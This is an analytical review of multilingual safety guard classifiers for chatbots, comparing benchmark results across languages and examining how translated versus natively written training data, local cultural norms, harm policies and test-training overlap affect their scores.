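- **Content generation.** The team listed things that people should not do in each country. It used templates to turn them into English prompts, GPT-4o answered them, and professional translators translated the results. Annotators labeled each item according to local norms and rules.

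The scores below measure the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, researchers vary the guard's threshold from strict to lax, plot precision against recall at each setting, and measure the area under the line. A perfect guard scores 100. A guard that guesses at random scores about the same as the percentage of unsafe items in the test. These are the results for prompts, with English first and the average of the other languages second:

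| Guard | General | In the wild | Content generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Ministral) | 93.8 / 88.3 | 98.9 / 95.5 | 49.9 / 41.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 93.9 / 90.4 | 97.4 / 95.6 | 55.4 / 44.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 94.8 / 91.0 | 98.7 / 98.0 | 54.2 / 47.6 |
| ShieldGemma (27 billion) | 86.0 / 82.5 | 98.0 / 96.0 | 58.7 / 59.4 |
| SEA-Guard (8 billion) | 95.7 / 93.0 | 99.2 / 98.6 | 61.2 / 59.0 |

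The figures come from *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team. Small differences may not mean much. For example, Qwen3Guard scored 95.3 on the native prompts in Southeast Asian languages in the first paper and 98.0 in the second.

**The guards did well on the natively written prompts.** On these prompts, PolyGuard scored 3.4 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English, compared with 5.5 points lower on the edited translations. If training on translations had left PolyGuard unable to handle native wording, the drop should have been larger on the native prompts. PolyGuard's training data also includes only one of the seven languages, Thai.

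The native prompts may be unusually easy, however. Tasawong and colleagues describe them as either clearly safe or clearly harmful. The annotators wrote each prompt in both English and their own language, so some may have written the English first and translated it. Annotators who know they are writing test items probably use less slang and make fewer mistakes than people chatting on their phones.

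#### Local taboos

Scores were much lower on the content-generation part, even in English. When a guard misses a Thai taboo in an English prompt, the cause is a gap in what it has learned about Thai customs or in the policy it applies, rather than a problem with the Thai language.

The drop looks larger than it is because the score for random guessing also drops. Guessing would score about 50 on the native prompts, half of which are unsafe. It would score lower on the content-generation part because annotators considered many of those prompts "sensitive", and the team counted these as safe. One commercial guard scored 30.0 in English, which suggests that guessing would score roughly 30 or less.

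Local annotators did not always agree with each other either. Thai annotators, for example, disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family is safe. Insulting the royal family is a crime in Thailand, while criticizing it is legal but offends some people.

The team also tried telling general-purpose models to consider the norms of the country in question. On prompts in Southeast Asian languages, this raised SEA-LION's score by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5 and Llama 3.3's by 2.7. SEA-LION was trained extensively on text from the region, so the instruction seems to help only if a model has already learned the local norms.

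#### SEA-Guard and SEALGuard

SEA-Guard is the team's attempt to supply that knowledge. Its training data is in-language synthetic text, with 870,000 samples per language:

1. A model writes guidelines for a subject in a particular country, such as Indonesian food or Thai festivals.
2. SEA-LION writes prompts in the target language from the viewpoint of a person of a given age, sex and country. Four models answer them.
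3. A model labels each text ten times, and the average decides whether it is safe, sensitive or harmful.
4. A simple word-counting classifier looks for samples whose label is obvious from their vocabulary, and the team removes them.

Native speakers checked 3,200 samples and found that about 80% were good, 12% had the right label but awkward wording, and 8% had problems with both.

On the local taboos, SEA-Guard scored 59.0 in the Southeast Asian languages, well ahead of PolyGuard, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the weakness of guards such as PolyGuard to translated training data. But ShieldGemma, a Google guard designed mainly for English, scored 59.4. It is more than three times as large as this version of SEA-Guard, which may make up for a lack of local training data. On answers, ShieldGemma scored only 58.2, compared with SEA-Guard's 71.3, but Qwen3Guard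 scored 71.1 without SEA-Guard's data.

The team did not train the same base model on translated data, which would have been the most direct comparison. In preliminary experiments, for which the paper gives no figures, adding general safety data to SEA-Guard's training set improved its scores on general tests but lowered them on local subjects.

The benefits of local data can also be limited to the language variety it covers. LionGuard 2, which did so well on Singlish, scored only 78.5 on the native prompts in the seven languages, about 17 points below PolyGuard. Its training data had almost no text written entirely in any of those languages.

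SEALGuard, another regional guard, is weak evidence for local data because descriptions of its benchmark conflict. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Southeast Asian language model and reported an F1 of 98 on their own benchmark, up from 26 before fine-tuning. Lemofouet and colleagues describe the benchmark's prompts as locally sourced and translated, but Tasawong and colleagues say the benchmark is WildGuardMix, translated with Google Translate and not checked by humans. If Tasawong and colleagues are right, the score of 98 is not evidence about locally collected text.

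### African subjects in translated text

*UbuntuGuard* covers local subjects, although its African-language text is machine-translated. Doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other professionals in six African countries wrote the original questions. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot follows the rules and another in which it breaks them.

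The guards had to detect broken rules under three conditions:

| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek (general-purpose) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

PolyGuard appears to handle African languages better than English, which *UbuntuGuard* presents as relative robustness. But PolyGuard may simply have flagged unfamiliar text more often, since it missed fewer violations in the African languages than in English. Flagging more text could by itself raise the F1 score. If half of the conversations break the rules, labelling every one a violation would give an F1 of about 66.7, which is higher than PolyGuard, Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard scored, even in English.

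The low scores in English suggest that the main problem is the task. These three guards learned fixed categories of harm, but the benchmark tests whether they can tell if a chatbot followed a particular set of rules. If a rule required the chatbot to recommend a local clinic, an answer that left this out would break the rule without being unsafe under PolyGuard's policy. DeepSeek's English score of 98.4 shows that a model that applies the rules it is given can find the violations easily.

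The drop within each row is a better measure of the effect of language than the difference between guards. Even DeepSeek lost about 18 points when everything was in an African language. Translation errors may explain some of this loss, since native speakers checked only 20 examples in each of four languages.

### The Chinese political test: language, culture or policy?

The largest gap between PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard is on Qwen's own test of politically sensitive content in Chinese. It has 1,412 prompts, of which 862 are labeled harmful, and 4,038 answers, half of them harmful. Qwen compared several guards on this set and on Chinese translations of public English tests. These are the F1 scores:

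| Guard | Political prompts | Political answers | Translated WildGuardMix prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), strict | 88.6 | 90.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion), loose | 72.3 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 48.3 | 46.5 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 19.8 | 28.0 | 70.3 |
| WildGuard | 17.8 | 17.7 | 82.0 |

An F1 of 48.3 means PolyGuard caught between 32% and 40% of the harmful political prompts, assuming its flags were at least as accurate as random ones. Labeling every prompt "unsafe" would have given an F1 of about 76.

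Language cannot explain most of the gap. PolyGuard did almost as well as Qwen3Guard on the translated WildGuardMix prompts, so it can classify harmful requests in Chinese. It might still miss the nicknames and coded expressions that Chinese speakers use for political subjects, which are unlikely to appear in translations from English. Qwen has not said who wrote the political prompts, so it is unclear whether they contain such expressions.

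Culture, in the sense of knowledge about China, probably matters more. Qwen defines politically sensitive content as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or harm society. A guard needs some information about a Chinese official to recognize a false claim about that person.

Policy is probably the largest factor. PolyGuard uses Llama Guard's harm categories, which include defamation and elections but have no general category for false claims about governments or history. A guard that recognizes such a claim as false can still correctly label it "safe" under its own policy. Qwen3Guard, by contrast, learned the policy from the team that built the test.

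Qwen3Guard's results support this explanation. Its score on the political prompts falls by 16 points in loose mode, which treats "controversial" items as safe. Its score on the translated WildGuardMix prompts falls by only about three points. Qwen3Guard evidently labels many of the political prompts controversial, so whether they count as harmful depends on the policy.

Policy alone probably doesn't explain the results, because PolyGuard did much better than WildGuard even though both were trained on WildGuardMix. PolyGuard was also trained on Chinese data and real chat logs, and was built on a Qwen base model, any of which could have helped.

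Outsiders can't examine the labels because the test is not public, but the Qwen team could separate the three explanations without much work. It could translate the test into English and run PolyGuard again. If the score rose sharply, language would be an important cause. It could also add its definition of politically sensitive content to the list of categories that Llama Guard 3 receives with each prompt. A large improvement would suggest that the difference in policy was a cause. Any prompts that Llama Guard 3 still missed when given both the English translation and the definition would be the most likely to require local knowledge that it lacks.

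## How much of a guard's skill in other languages comes from its base model?

Most of a guard's skill in Spanish or Chinese probably comes from its base model. But guards trained only on English safety data do badly in Arabic or Thai, and translated data helps a great deal there. Base models usually learn from text in dozens of languages before any safety training, so a good score in Korean doesn't by itself show that Korean safety data, translated or native, improved the guard.

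### How training carries over between languages

A language model turns each sentence into lists of numbers called its representation. Pretraining on many languages tends to give sentences with similar meanings similar representations, even when they share no words. During safety training, a guard learns which representations go with the label "unsafe". If "How can I steal a car?" and *Wie kann ich ein Auto stehlen?* have nearly the same representation, a guard that learned to flag the English question will probably flag the German one too, even if its safety training included no German examples. This is called cross-lingual transfer.

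LionGuard 2 shows the effect clearly because its safety training left the embedding model unchanged. Tan and colleagues trained the same small classifier with several embedding models. They also measured how similar each model's embeddings of English sentences were to those of their Tamil translations (1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated):

| Embedding model | English–Tamil similarity | F1 on RabakBench's Tamil items |
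|---|---|---|
| Cohere v4.0 | 0.351 | 3.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.641 | 51.0 |
| Cohere multilingual v3.0 | 0.696 | 56.4 |
| Arctic-Embed 2.0 | 0.739 | 41.7 |
| OpenAI (used in LionGuard 2) | below 0.641 | 66.6 |

The Tamil score ranged from 3.8 to 66.6, even though every row used the same training texts, which contained almost no Tamil. Cohere v4.0 gave English and Tamil such different embeddings that almost nothing learned from English carried over to Tamil.

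Similarity alone doesn't ensure a good score. Arctic-Embed had the highest similarity but a mediocre Tamil score. It also had the lowest score on Singlish, the main language of the training data, so its embeddings may separate harmful sentences from harmless ones poorly in every language. Tan and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's model did best because its embeddings are longer and can capture finer distinctions.

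### Guards trained only on English

Comparing a multilingual guard with a guard whose safety training was in English can show what non-English data adds. Several teams have tested both kinds on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts.

*RTP-LX* (De Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) started with 1,000 English prompts from a large set of toxic Reddit sentences. Half were openly toxic, and half were milder openings that had led to toxic continuations. For each of the other languages, one professional translator adapted the prompts, replacing American references with local ones where possible. The team also added 50 to 100 prompts per language that had to be specific to the culture, hard to translate into English and free of swear words. In most of these languages, more than 90% of the prompts are therefore human translations.

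Three professional annotators who had not worked on the translations scored each prompt for overall toxicity and seven kinds of harm, including insults and microaggressions. Their agreement averaged 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The vast majority of the prompts are harmful, so precision is close to 100% for almost any guard, and F1 mostly reflects recall.

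Qwen ran WildGuard, which had English safety training, and the Qwen2.5 version of PolyGuard on this test:

| Language | WildGuard (F1) | PolyGuard (F1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9 | 91.2 | −2.7 |
| Chinese | 80.6 | 89.1 | +8.5 |
| Spanish | 80.3 | 89.0 | +8.7 |
| French | 74.8 | 89.4 | +14.6 |
| Italian | 74.6 | 89.3 | +14.7 |
| Russian | 63.9 | 91.3 | +27.4 |
| Indonesian | 41.5 | 74.6 | +33.1 |
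| Korean | 52.9 | 86.9 | +34.0 |
| Japanese | 53.1 | 90.2 | +37.1 |
| Arabic | 17.3 | 84.9 | +67.6 |
| 30 others | 37.5 | 78.6 | +41.1 |

If precision is near 100%, WildGuard caught about 10% of the toxic Arabic prompts and PolyGuard about 74%. In Chinese the figures are about 68% and 80%, so WildGuard achieved most of PolyGuard's recall with English training alone.

Both guards were trained on WildGuardMix, but PolyGuard also had chat logs, another set of harm categories and a different base model, so the differences between their results don't measure the effect of translated data alone. In Indonesian, for example, PolyGuard did 33 points better than WildGuard, although Indonesian is not one of PolyGuard's 17 languages. That gain could come from its base model, transfer from the other languages and perhaps a few stray Indonesian chat logs.

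#### A closer match

Joshi and colleagues compared two NVIDIA guards with the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same English source data. The older one learned from the English data only, while the newer one, a plain version of CultureGuard without cultural adaptation, also learned from translations into eight languages. These are their F1 scores on RTP-LX:

| Language | English data only | With translations | Gain |
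|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.27 | 97.00 | −0.3 |
| Spanish | 83.05 | 92.08 | +9.0 |
| French | 79.49 | 93.34 | +13.9 |
| Chinese | 77.46 | 93.79 | +16.3 |
| German | 74.74 | 91.08 | +16.3 |
| Hindi | 59.43 | 87.49 | +28.1 |
| Japanese | 58.43 | 91.68 | +33.3 |
| Thai | 43.64 | 81.16 | +37.5 |
| Arabic | 24.54 | 85.85 | +61.3 |

The pattern closely resembles that for WildGuard and PolyGuard, with small gains in Spanish and a very large one in Arabic. Both NVIDIA guards have the same base model, so the translations are the most likely cause. But the newer guard was also trained on far more samples, and NVIDIA may have changed other training settings.

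Translated training data helped less with judging chatbots' answers than with judging prompts. On CultureGuard's own test set, which is machine-translated, this data raised the average F1 in the eight other languages from 61.1 to 84.6 for prompts, but only from 77.9 to 85.2 for answers. Answers are usually longer, so they give a guard that is weak in a language more evidence to use.

#### The base model without safety training

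Joshi and colleagues also used the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B as a guard. They gave it CultureGuard's instructions but no safety training as a guard. The results on CultureGuard's test set, averaged over all nine languages, are surprising:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts (F1) | Answers (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| Trained on English safety data | 63.9 | 79.0 |
| Trained on English data and translations | 84.8 | 85.5 |

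The English-only guard judged prompts in other languages worse than its base model did. The base model averaged 77.6 across all nine languages, so even with a perfect score in English, it must have averaged at least about 75 in the other eight. The English-only guard averaged 61 in those eight.

English-only training may have taught the guard to recognize harm partly by its English wording and to call most other text safe. Its recall on MultiJail, whose non-English prompts are human translations, did fall from 92% in English to 55% in Chinese and 43% in Arabic.

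The measured benefit of translations therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Training on them raised scores for prompts by 21 points compared with the English-only guard, but by only 7 compared with the untrained model. Part of the 21-point gain probably came from restoring an ability that the base model already had and that English-only training had weakened.

### Model size, and where to draw the line

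Qwen released Qwen3Guard in three sizes and describes a single training set for all of them. Differences in their performance should therefore come mainly from the base models.

Strict mode, which counts "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, and loose mode, which counts them as safe, are two ways of reading the same model's output. These are the F1 scores on RTP-LX:

| Size (parameters) | English, strict | English, loose | 30 others, strict | 30 others, loose |
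|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.2 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 37.5 |
| 4 billion | 91.6 | 73.8 | 79.8 | 40.7 |
| 8 billion | 92.1 | 74.8 | 83.9 | 43.9 |

In strict mode, going from the smallest model to the largest adds only 2 points in English but almost 12 in the 30 other languages. Probably more than 20 of those 30 are missing from the training data, though German, Portuguese and Thai are in it. Qwen credits its base model's multilingual abilities for the good results in the missing languages, and the effect of size supports this.

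The mode affects scores even more than model size does. In the 30 languages, the largest model's score falls 40 points in loose mode, from 83.9 to 43.9, while the gap between English and those languages in strict mode is only about 8 points. Using the wrong mode for an application would therefore lower the score far more than working in a less common language.

But the effect of mode depends on the language. Loose mode lowers the score by 17 points in English and by 40 in the other languages. If precision is near 100%, the largest model called about 60% of the toxic English prompts "unsafe" and another 26% "controversial". In the other languages, it called about 28% "unsafe" and 44% "controversial". Most of these prompts are translations of the same English texts, so differences in subject can't explain much of this gap. The guard may be less certain in languages it knows less well, or the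 translations may be milder. Strict mode hides the shift from "unsafe" to "controversial" because it counts both verdicts as unsafe.

A guard can also do poorly on RTP-LX for reasons that have little to do with language. Llama Guard 3 scored 50.0 in English and 46.0 in the 30 other languages. Its policy has no general category for insults or vulgarity, so it would probably label many RTP-LX prompts safe even with perfect language skills.

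#### Averages that use the better mode

Qwen's published averages for Qwen3Guard use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. This makes no difference on RTP-LX, where strict mode always scores higher. But on seven English prompt benchmarks, the largest model's average of 90.0 combines strict scores on five with loose scores on two. With a single mode throughout, it averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, both slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0.

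Choosing the mode for each benchmark is a reasonable way to show that the guard can follow different policies. But the other guards in the comparison had no such choice, and a company using Qwen3Guard would have to choose a mode without knowing the right answers.

### From a few languages to many

If transfer works well enough, developers don't need safety data in every language. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages by training on only 13. Their guard is based on XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages:

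1. They translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages and calculated XLM-R's average representation for each language.
2. A clustering program sorted the languages into eight groups with similar representations.
3. From each group they chose one or two languages with plenty of data, such as Hindi, Arabic and Finnish.
4. They machine-translated an English safety dataset into these languages and trained the guard on English and the 12 translations.

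They then tested it on six English benchmarks, machine-translated into 11 languages absent from the safety training, including Icelandic, Hausa and Thai. The larger version, with 0.56 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.8 in the new languages.

That drop is remarkably small, but false alarms may be masking a larger one. On the three benchmarks that contain only harmful requests (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2K), the guard averaged 88.7 in English and 89.0 in the new languages. On the three that also include harmless items, it averaged 84.0 in English and 80.5 in the new languages. A guard that flagged text more readily in unfamiliar languages would produce this pattern.

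#### Training on the language itself

Bansal and Mishra also trained separate guards on single languages. On Assamese tests, a guard trained only on Assamese translations scored 84.7 and one trained only on Hindi translations scored 83.9. On Sindhi tests, the Sindhi guard scored 85.6 and the Hindi guard 86.1. Translating the training data into Assamese or Sindhi brought almost no benefit over using Hindi.

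Good Assamese data might still help. Translation into Assamese is probably worse than into Hindi, and errors in the translated training data could cancel the advantage of using the right language. The tests were machine-translated too, so a guard couldn't score higher by being better at Assamese as people really write it.

Training data in a related language usually worked better, but not by much. On six Indian languages, a guard trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the guard trained on Chinese scored 85.8 and the one trained on Hindi scored 85.1. Training on Hindi and Chinese together gave the best results in both groups.

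CREST's results on untranslated text are mixed. On IndicSafe, which Bansal and Mishra describe as a native dataset in Indian languages, the larger version of CREST scored 81.8, slightly below its 84.9 on an English translation of the same dataset. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, another dataset they call native, it scored 56.8, which they take as a sign of the gap between translated and natural text. But the smaller version scored 69.4 on the same data, and WalledGuard, an English-only guard, scored 67.4, so the test may depend more on knowledge of local customs than on skill in other languages.

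#### Four languages instead of twelve

Joshi and colleagues varied the number of languages in CultureGuard's training data and tested each version in 17 languages, using translated test sets:

| Training languages | Absent from training | CultureGuard prompts (F1) | PolyGuardPrompts, prompts only (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (English, Hindi) | 15 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 (plus Arabic, Japanese) | 13 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
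| 6 | 11 | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| 9 | 8 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| 12 | 5 | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Adding Arabic and Japanese to the training data raised the average on PolyGuardPrompts by almost 8 points, or 134 points in total across the 17 languages. Those two languages could hardly account for the whole gain, since their scores differ by only about 61 points combined between the English-only guard and the finished CultureGuard. Languages absent from the training data must have improved as well.

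Adding translated data for eight more languages, including German, French, Spanish and Chinese, helped very little. Going from four languages to twelve improved results on CultureGuard's prompts by one point. If all of that improvement came from the eight added languages, they gained only about 2 points each, on average, from having their own translated data. Joshi and colleagues don't give separate averages for languages in and out of the training data, so the exact benefit is unknown.

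#### Chinese and Malay without Chinese or Malay texts

LionGuard 2 offers some evidence from text that wasn't translated. Its training data had little Chinese or Malay beyond the words mixed into Singlish. It scored 87.8 and 78.4 on the Chinese and Malay versions of RabakBench, which are translations, but Tan and colleagues' tables are inconsistent about which score belongs to which language.

Native speakers then wrote 391 new test cases. On these, LionGuard 2 beat the best of five other guards by 2.4% in Chinese and 8.3% in Malay, but did only moderately well in Tamil. It had an advantage because its developers built the test around their own harm categories. Still, it did well on native Chinese after training on Singlish and English, so a guard doesn't always need training text in a language to classify what native speakers write.

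### Where more data could still help

A fair comparison of translated and native data needs more than equal amounts of text and the same labelers. Every guard should also have the same base model, harm policy, threshold and English training data. To measure what Thai data adds, for example, researchers would also need three guards without any Thai safety data:

- the base model with instructions only
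- a guard trained on the English data
- a guard trained on the English data and translations into several languages other than Thai

The last baseline is the most important, and researchers leave it out most often. If it already scores 80 in Thai and adding Thai translations raises the score to 82, the translations add 2 points, however badly an English-only guard does. Native Thai data should be measured against the same baseline.

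On RTP-LX, an NVIDIA guard trained on translations was still 16 points worse in Thai than in English, 11 points worse in Arabic and about 10 points worse in Hindi, but less than 4 points worse in Chinese and French. These gaps are a rough estimate of how much room for improvement is left. More translated or natively collected data could therefore still help noticeably in Thai, Arabic and Hindi, but not much in Chinese or French, at least on text like that in RTP-LX.

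Native French data might still be valuable for recent slang or local harms, which make up only a small part of RTP-LX. Every embedding model that Tan and colleagues tried did poorly in Tamil, so a better base model might help more there than either native or translated safety data.

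## What does a high score mean when the test resembles the training data?

PolyGuard has an F1 of 87.1 on harmful requests in PolyGuardPrompts, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. The benchmark comes from the test portion of the dataset that supplied most of PolyGuard's training text. Some of the 19-point lead may therefore reflect familiarity with that dataset and would disappear on other text. The size of this effect depends on what the test and training data share.

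### Five kinds of resemblance

From the strongest to the weakest, a test can share the following with a guard's training data:

- **The same items.** A guard that has already seen a test prompt can recall its label instead of judging it. This can raise recall and precision all the way to 100% without making the guard better at anything else. Developers can search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Outsiders can reword the test items and see whether the score drops.
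- **Another split of the same dataset.** The test items are new, but the same models wrote them, using the same jailbreak tricks. The guard may have learned habits of wording particular to that dataset. A warning sign is a lead over other guards that shrinks on outside tests.
- **The same translator.** Suppose a translation system regularly turns "put down" a dog into the German for "lay down". With label copying, the guard learns to flag a harmless German phrase. A test with the same mistake and a copied label then counts the flag as correct. Retranslating the test with another system would expose this.
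- **The same labeler or policy.** The guard learns one labeler's judgments, mistakes included, and gains points by repeating them. To check, people can relabel a sample of the test and see whether the guard agrees more with the original labels than with theirs.
- **The same mix of topics.** This distorts averages. A guard that catches 95% of sexual content and 60% of fraud has a recall of 88% if four fifths of the unsafe items are sexual, but 67% if four fifths are fraud. Separate scores for each topic solve the problem.

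Several of these usually occur together. PolyGuardPrompts shares its source dataset, labeling method and topics with PolyGuard's training data, but not its translator. Here are the clearest cases among the guards covered so far:

| Shared | Guard and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly some items, and the topics | PolyGuard on ToxicChat, which like its chat logs records real chatbot conversations | Recall of 97.7%; the best other guard has 69.3% |
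| Source dataset and labeling method | PolyGuard on PolyGuardPrompts | F1 of 87.1 on requests; Llama Guard 3 has 68.0 |
| Source dataset | NVIDIA's NemoGuard on Aegis 2.0 | Narrowly first on both prompts and answers, but on none of 12 other English test sets |
| Translator | Qwen3Guard on Chinese versions of English tests | A larger lead over PolyGuard than in English on some answers, but hardly on prompts |
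| Policy | Llama Guard 3 on Meta's internal French test | F1 of 94.3; 67.1 on PolyGuard's French answers |

PolyGuard's high recall on ToxicChat may come as much from frequent flagging as from training on similar conversations. In Qwen's comparison, its F1 on ToxicChat was only 71.5. If the PolyGuard and Qwen teams used the same items, its precision was about 56%, so nearly half of its flags were false alarms.

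### PolyGuard's lead at home and away

A rough way to estimate PolyGuard's home advantage is to compare its lead on PolyGuardPrompts with its lead on the non-English parts of Multilingual Bench, the group of four outside datasets. The figures below are for the Qwen2.5 version and come from the scores that Kumar and colleagues published:

| Other guard | PolyGuard's lead on PolyGuardPrompts requests | PolyGuard's lead on non-English outside tests |
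|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 20.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.1 | 11.8 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| DuoGuard | 24.5 | 26.9 |
| MD Judge | 43.6 | 31.1 |
| Average | 26.8 | 18.8 |

PolyGuard still beats every other guard on the outside tests, so most of its lead doesn't come from being tested on data that resembles its training data. Its average lead is eight points smaller on those tests, although its lead over DuoGuard is slightly larger. Eight points is only a rough estimate of how much the resemblance helps, because the tests also differ in difficulty and policy. For example, all the guards do badly on XSafety's translations, which leaves little room for a large lead.

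Guard rankings can depend on which test a buyer checks. Aegis-Defensive looks far worse than PolyGuard on PolyGuardPrompts but almost as good on the outside tests.

PolyGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 is also smaller on harmful answers, at 74.1 to 65.7. Llama Guard 3 is slightly better at listing exactly the harm categories that an answer violates (87.2% to 86.7%). It may have its own advantage here, because it uses the same categories as PolyGuard and helped assign them to the WildGuardMix items. Another reason, according to Kumar and colleagues, is that Llama Guard 3 usually names just one category, while PolyGuard names several and so has more chances to be wrong.

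Training on data from the same source as the test doesn't guarantee the highest score, either. On the answers in PolyGuard's own test set, Qwen reports an average F1 of 77.6 for its largest guard and 74.0 for PolyGuard. Even the smallest Qwen3Guard, with less than a tenth of PolyGuard's parameters, scored 74.2. This is strong evidence that a better guard can overcome the advantage of a shared source, unless Qwen3Guard was also trained on WildGuardMix. That can't be ruled out, because Qwen doesn't name its English sources.

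### Qwen3Guard's translator and Meta's warning

Qwen used its own translation system, Qwen-MT, both for training data and for the Chinese versions of four public English datasets. PolyGuard's Chinese training text came from a different system, TowerInstruct. If familiarity with Qwen-MT helps, Qwen3Guard's lead over PolyGuard should be larger on the Chinese versions than on the English originals. These are the leads in F1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model in strict mode:

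| Test | English original | Chinese translation |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat prompts | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| WildGuardMix prompts | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| BeaverTails answers | +7.1 | +8.0 |
| WildGuardMix answers | +1.0 | +7.5 |
| XSTest answers | +28.7 | +34.0 |

The prompts show almost no sign of an advantage. The lead grows by five or six points on two of the three sets of answers, but Qwen3Guard also had a lot of Chinese training data and may simply be better at Chinese.

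Qwen-MT may not have produced any of that Chinese data, since Qwen doesn't name the languages it translated from. An easy way to test whether the translator matters would be to retranslate the four datasets with Google Translate and run both guards again.

Qwen's in-house political test has a much clearer effect on the published Chinese averages. Qwen3Guard leads PolyGuard by 85.1 to 68.4 on prompts when the test is included. Removing it cuts the lead from about 17 points to 5, even with the better of Qwen3Guard's two modes used for each remaining test. If Qwen3Guard is scored only in strict mode on those tests, PolyGuard is slightly ahead, at 78.5 to 78.0.

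Meta warns in Llama Guard 3's model card that each guard should do better on tests that match its own policy. On Meta's internal tests, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 94.3 in French, 87.5 in Spanish and 87.3 in Italian. Qwen measured the model's F1 on PolyGuard's answers in the same languages at 67.1, 67.2 and 66.4. These gaps of 20 to 27 points probably have other causes besides policy, since the tests may also differ in difficulty and in their share of unsafe items.

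### How a translated test can hide the value of native data

Suppose one German guard classifier is trained on translations and another on messages that German speakers typed. On a translated test, the first benefits from having been trained on text in the same style. The second can recognize slang and local scams, but this doesn't raise its score because the test contains neither. The two might score the same even if the second would catch far more harm in a real German chatbot.

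Research on other language tasks shows that this can happen. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) studied models that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The standard multilingual test for this task, XNLI, consists of English items and professional translations of them into 14 other languages.

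The team trained XLM-R, a multilingual model, on five versions of the same training set. One was the original English. Two were English text machine-translated into Spanish or Finnish and back, and the other two were machine translations into Spanish and Finnish. The team then had native speakers write a new Spanish test of 2,490 items, the same size as the XNLI set they used for comparison. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five training runs:

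| Training text | Spanish test translated from English | Test written in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 85.5 | 81.0 |
| English, via Spanish and back | 87.1 | 81.4 |
| English, via Finnish and back | 86.5 | 80.8 |
| Machine-translated Spanish | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| Machine-translated Finnish | 87.1 | 81.1 |

Training on translated text raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.0 points on the translated test. On the native test, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +0.4 points, about as much as it varies randomly between runs. Anyone who looked only at the translated test would conclude that translating the training data makes a model better at Spanish.

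The Finnish results make that conclusion even less likely. Training on Finnish improved performance on translated Spanish almost as much as training on Spanish did, so most of the benefit came from training on translated text rather than on Spanish.

Artetxe and colleagues traced much of the effect to word overlap. Models tend to predict that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. XNLI's translators worked on the two sentences separately, so a word that appeared in both could be translated two different ways. The model trained on original English labeled only 27.0% of the non-English items as "follows", when the correct share was 33.3%. Models trained on translations were less affected because their training data contained the same kind of mismatch.

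Training on translations also caused a weakness that didn't show up in XNLI scores. On a separate English test of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", accuracy fell from 78.4% with the original training text to 64.3% with the Finnish translation.

Guards might have a similar weakness when they judge whether a chatbot complied, because they may rely partly on words that the prompt and the answer share. PolyGuard's training pipeline translated text in separate chunks, which could reduce this overlap. But the effect depends on the task and on how translators work. Artetxe and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains in question-answering tests whose translators saw the question and the relevant passage together.

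#### Native and translated training data for chatbots

In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared native and translated training data directly. They fine-tuned eight base models to follow instructions in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. The native data came from Aya, a collection that volunteers wrote in their own languages. For the translated data, the team translated an equal number of Aya's English examples with Google Translate or the language model Command R. The Chinese sets had 3,944 examples each.

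The table shows accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice exams for two of the models. CMMLU is a Chinese exam built from Chinese sources, and MMLU is an American one:

| Model | Exam | Native data | Command R translations | Google translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion parameters | CMMLU | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| | MMLU, machine-translated | 52.9 | 52.6 | 51.8 |
| | MMLU, human-translated | 53.0 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
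| Qwen1.5, 14 billion parameters | CMMLU | 78.2 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| | MMLU, machine-translated | 61.3 | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| | MMLU, human-translated | 60.7 | 57.7 | 57.3 |

Native data gives the smaller model an advantage of about four points on the Chinese exam and at most two on the translated ones. A researcher with only the translated exams might decide that native data isn't worth paying for. The larger model's advantage from native data is bigger on the translated exams, so a translated test doesn't always hide the value of native data.

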